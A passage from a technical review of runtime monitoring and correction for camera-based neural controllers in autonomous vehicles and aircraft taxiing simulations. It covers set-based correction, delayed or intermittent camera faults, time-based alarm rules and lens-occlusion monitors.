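Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect vision, all 54 were safe. With the vision networks alone, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect vision. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not contain the true state. On data kept out of training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

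The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the correction, one of the three controllers became safe in all 15 of its previously unsafe scenarios, but another did so in only six, although all three used the same vision networks and correction. Perhaps the less successful controller drove the car into states that the training data covered badly. The correction also doesn't use the image, so if fog hides the car ahead, it relies on the vision networks' estimates alone.

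*GUARDIAN* (2026) also tests correction in the taxiing task, against deliberately altered images. It computes a set of states the aircraft could be in and adjusts the steering to be safe across the set. In the published example, this kept the aircraft on the runway when it would otherwise have left, and each step took about 0.03 seconds.

### Monitoring failures over time

Gupta and colleagues' monitor evaluates each image separately, and they suggest using earlier images as well. Earlier images matter because some camera faults can't be seen in a single frame. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) simulate a camera that delivers old frames. Each frame looks normal, but at 25 frames a second, a delay of 25 frames places a taxiing aircraft 5 m behind its true position. A monitor could catch this by comparing the movement in the images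 with wheel speed.

Other faults come and go. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes transient faults, such as a single bit flipped by electromagnetic interference, from intermittent ones, such as a loose connection that fails at certain temperatures. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that one wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, but a run of wrong outputs can, because other faults have time to occur. They propose monitoring the present, the recent past and the near future. So far they have tested only the present-time checks, using blur and brightness in pictures of welds. These checks detected 90% or more of the degraded images, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false.

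*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) gives such rules for a similar taxiing system. One rule ignores a heading estimate beyond 10 degrees if it lasts less than two seconds, and another allows at most three such glitches in 20 seconds. A third raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. With rules like these, the shadow of a small passing cloud would not stop the aircraft.

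The aircraft can also drift closer to the runway edge during a delay. At 5 m/s and 10 degrees off course, it drifts sideways by 0.87 m each second. In two seconds it drifts 1.7 m, which is harmless from the centreline but takes it off the runway if it started 9 m out. In ten seconds it drifts 8.7 m, nearly the distance from the centreline to the edge. The permitted delay should therefore shrink as the aircraft nears the edge, although the monitor may then depend on the same position estimate it is meant to check.

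He and colleagues also studied a local anomaly, dirt or an insect on the lens, which they simulated with a black square. The square did no harm in much of the image, but it was risky near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, which they suspect the network uses to find the centreline. Their proposed monitor finds the blocked part of the image, compares it with a map of the risky areas, and raises an alarm only if the blockage is in one of them and persists. They haven't reported how often the monitor is right, and another network would need its own map.

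A time rule needs a quantity to measure, such as a heading or a blocked area, and many scenes have no convenient one. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, instead apply time rules to a network's internal description of each image. An operator could specify, for example, that the view must not resemble a known failure for more than a few seconds. They tested the method on simulated robot arms, where its verdicts mostly matched the true sequence of events.

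All the taxiing results above come from simulators, which supply the true position for every image. The task remains a common benchmark, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it to check how faithfully a learned model reproduces the camera's view. Chakraborty and colleagues note that real measurements could replace the simulated images, but collecting examples of failure would risk a real aircraft leaving the runway.
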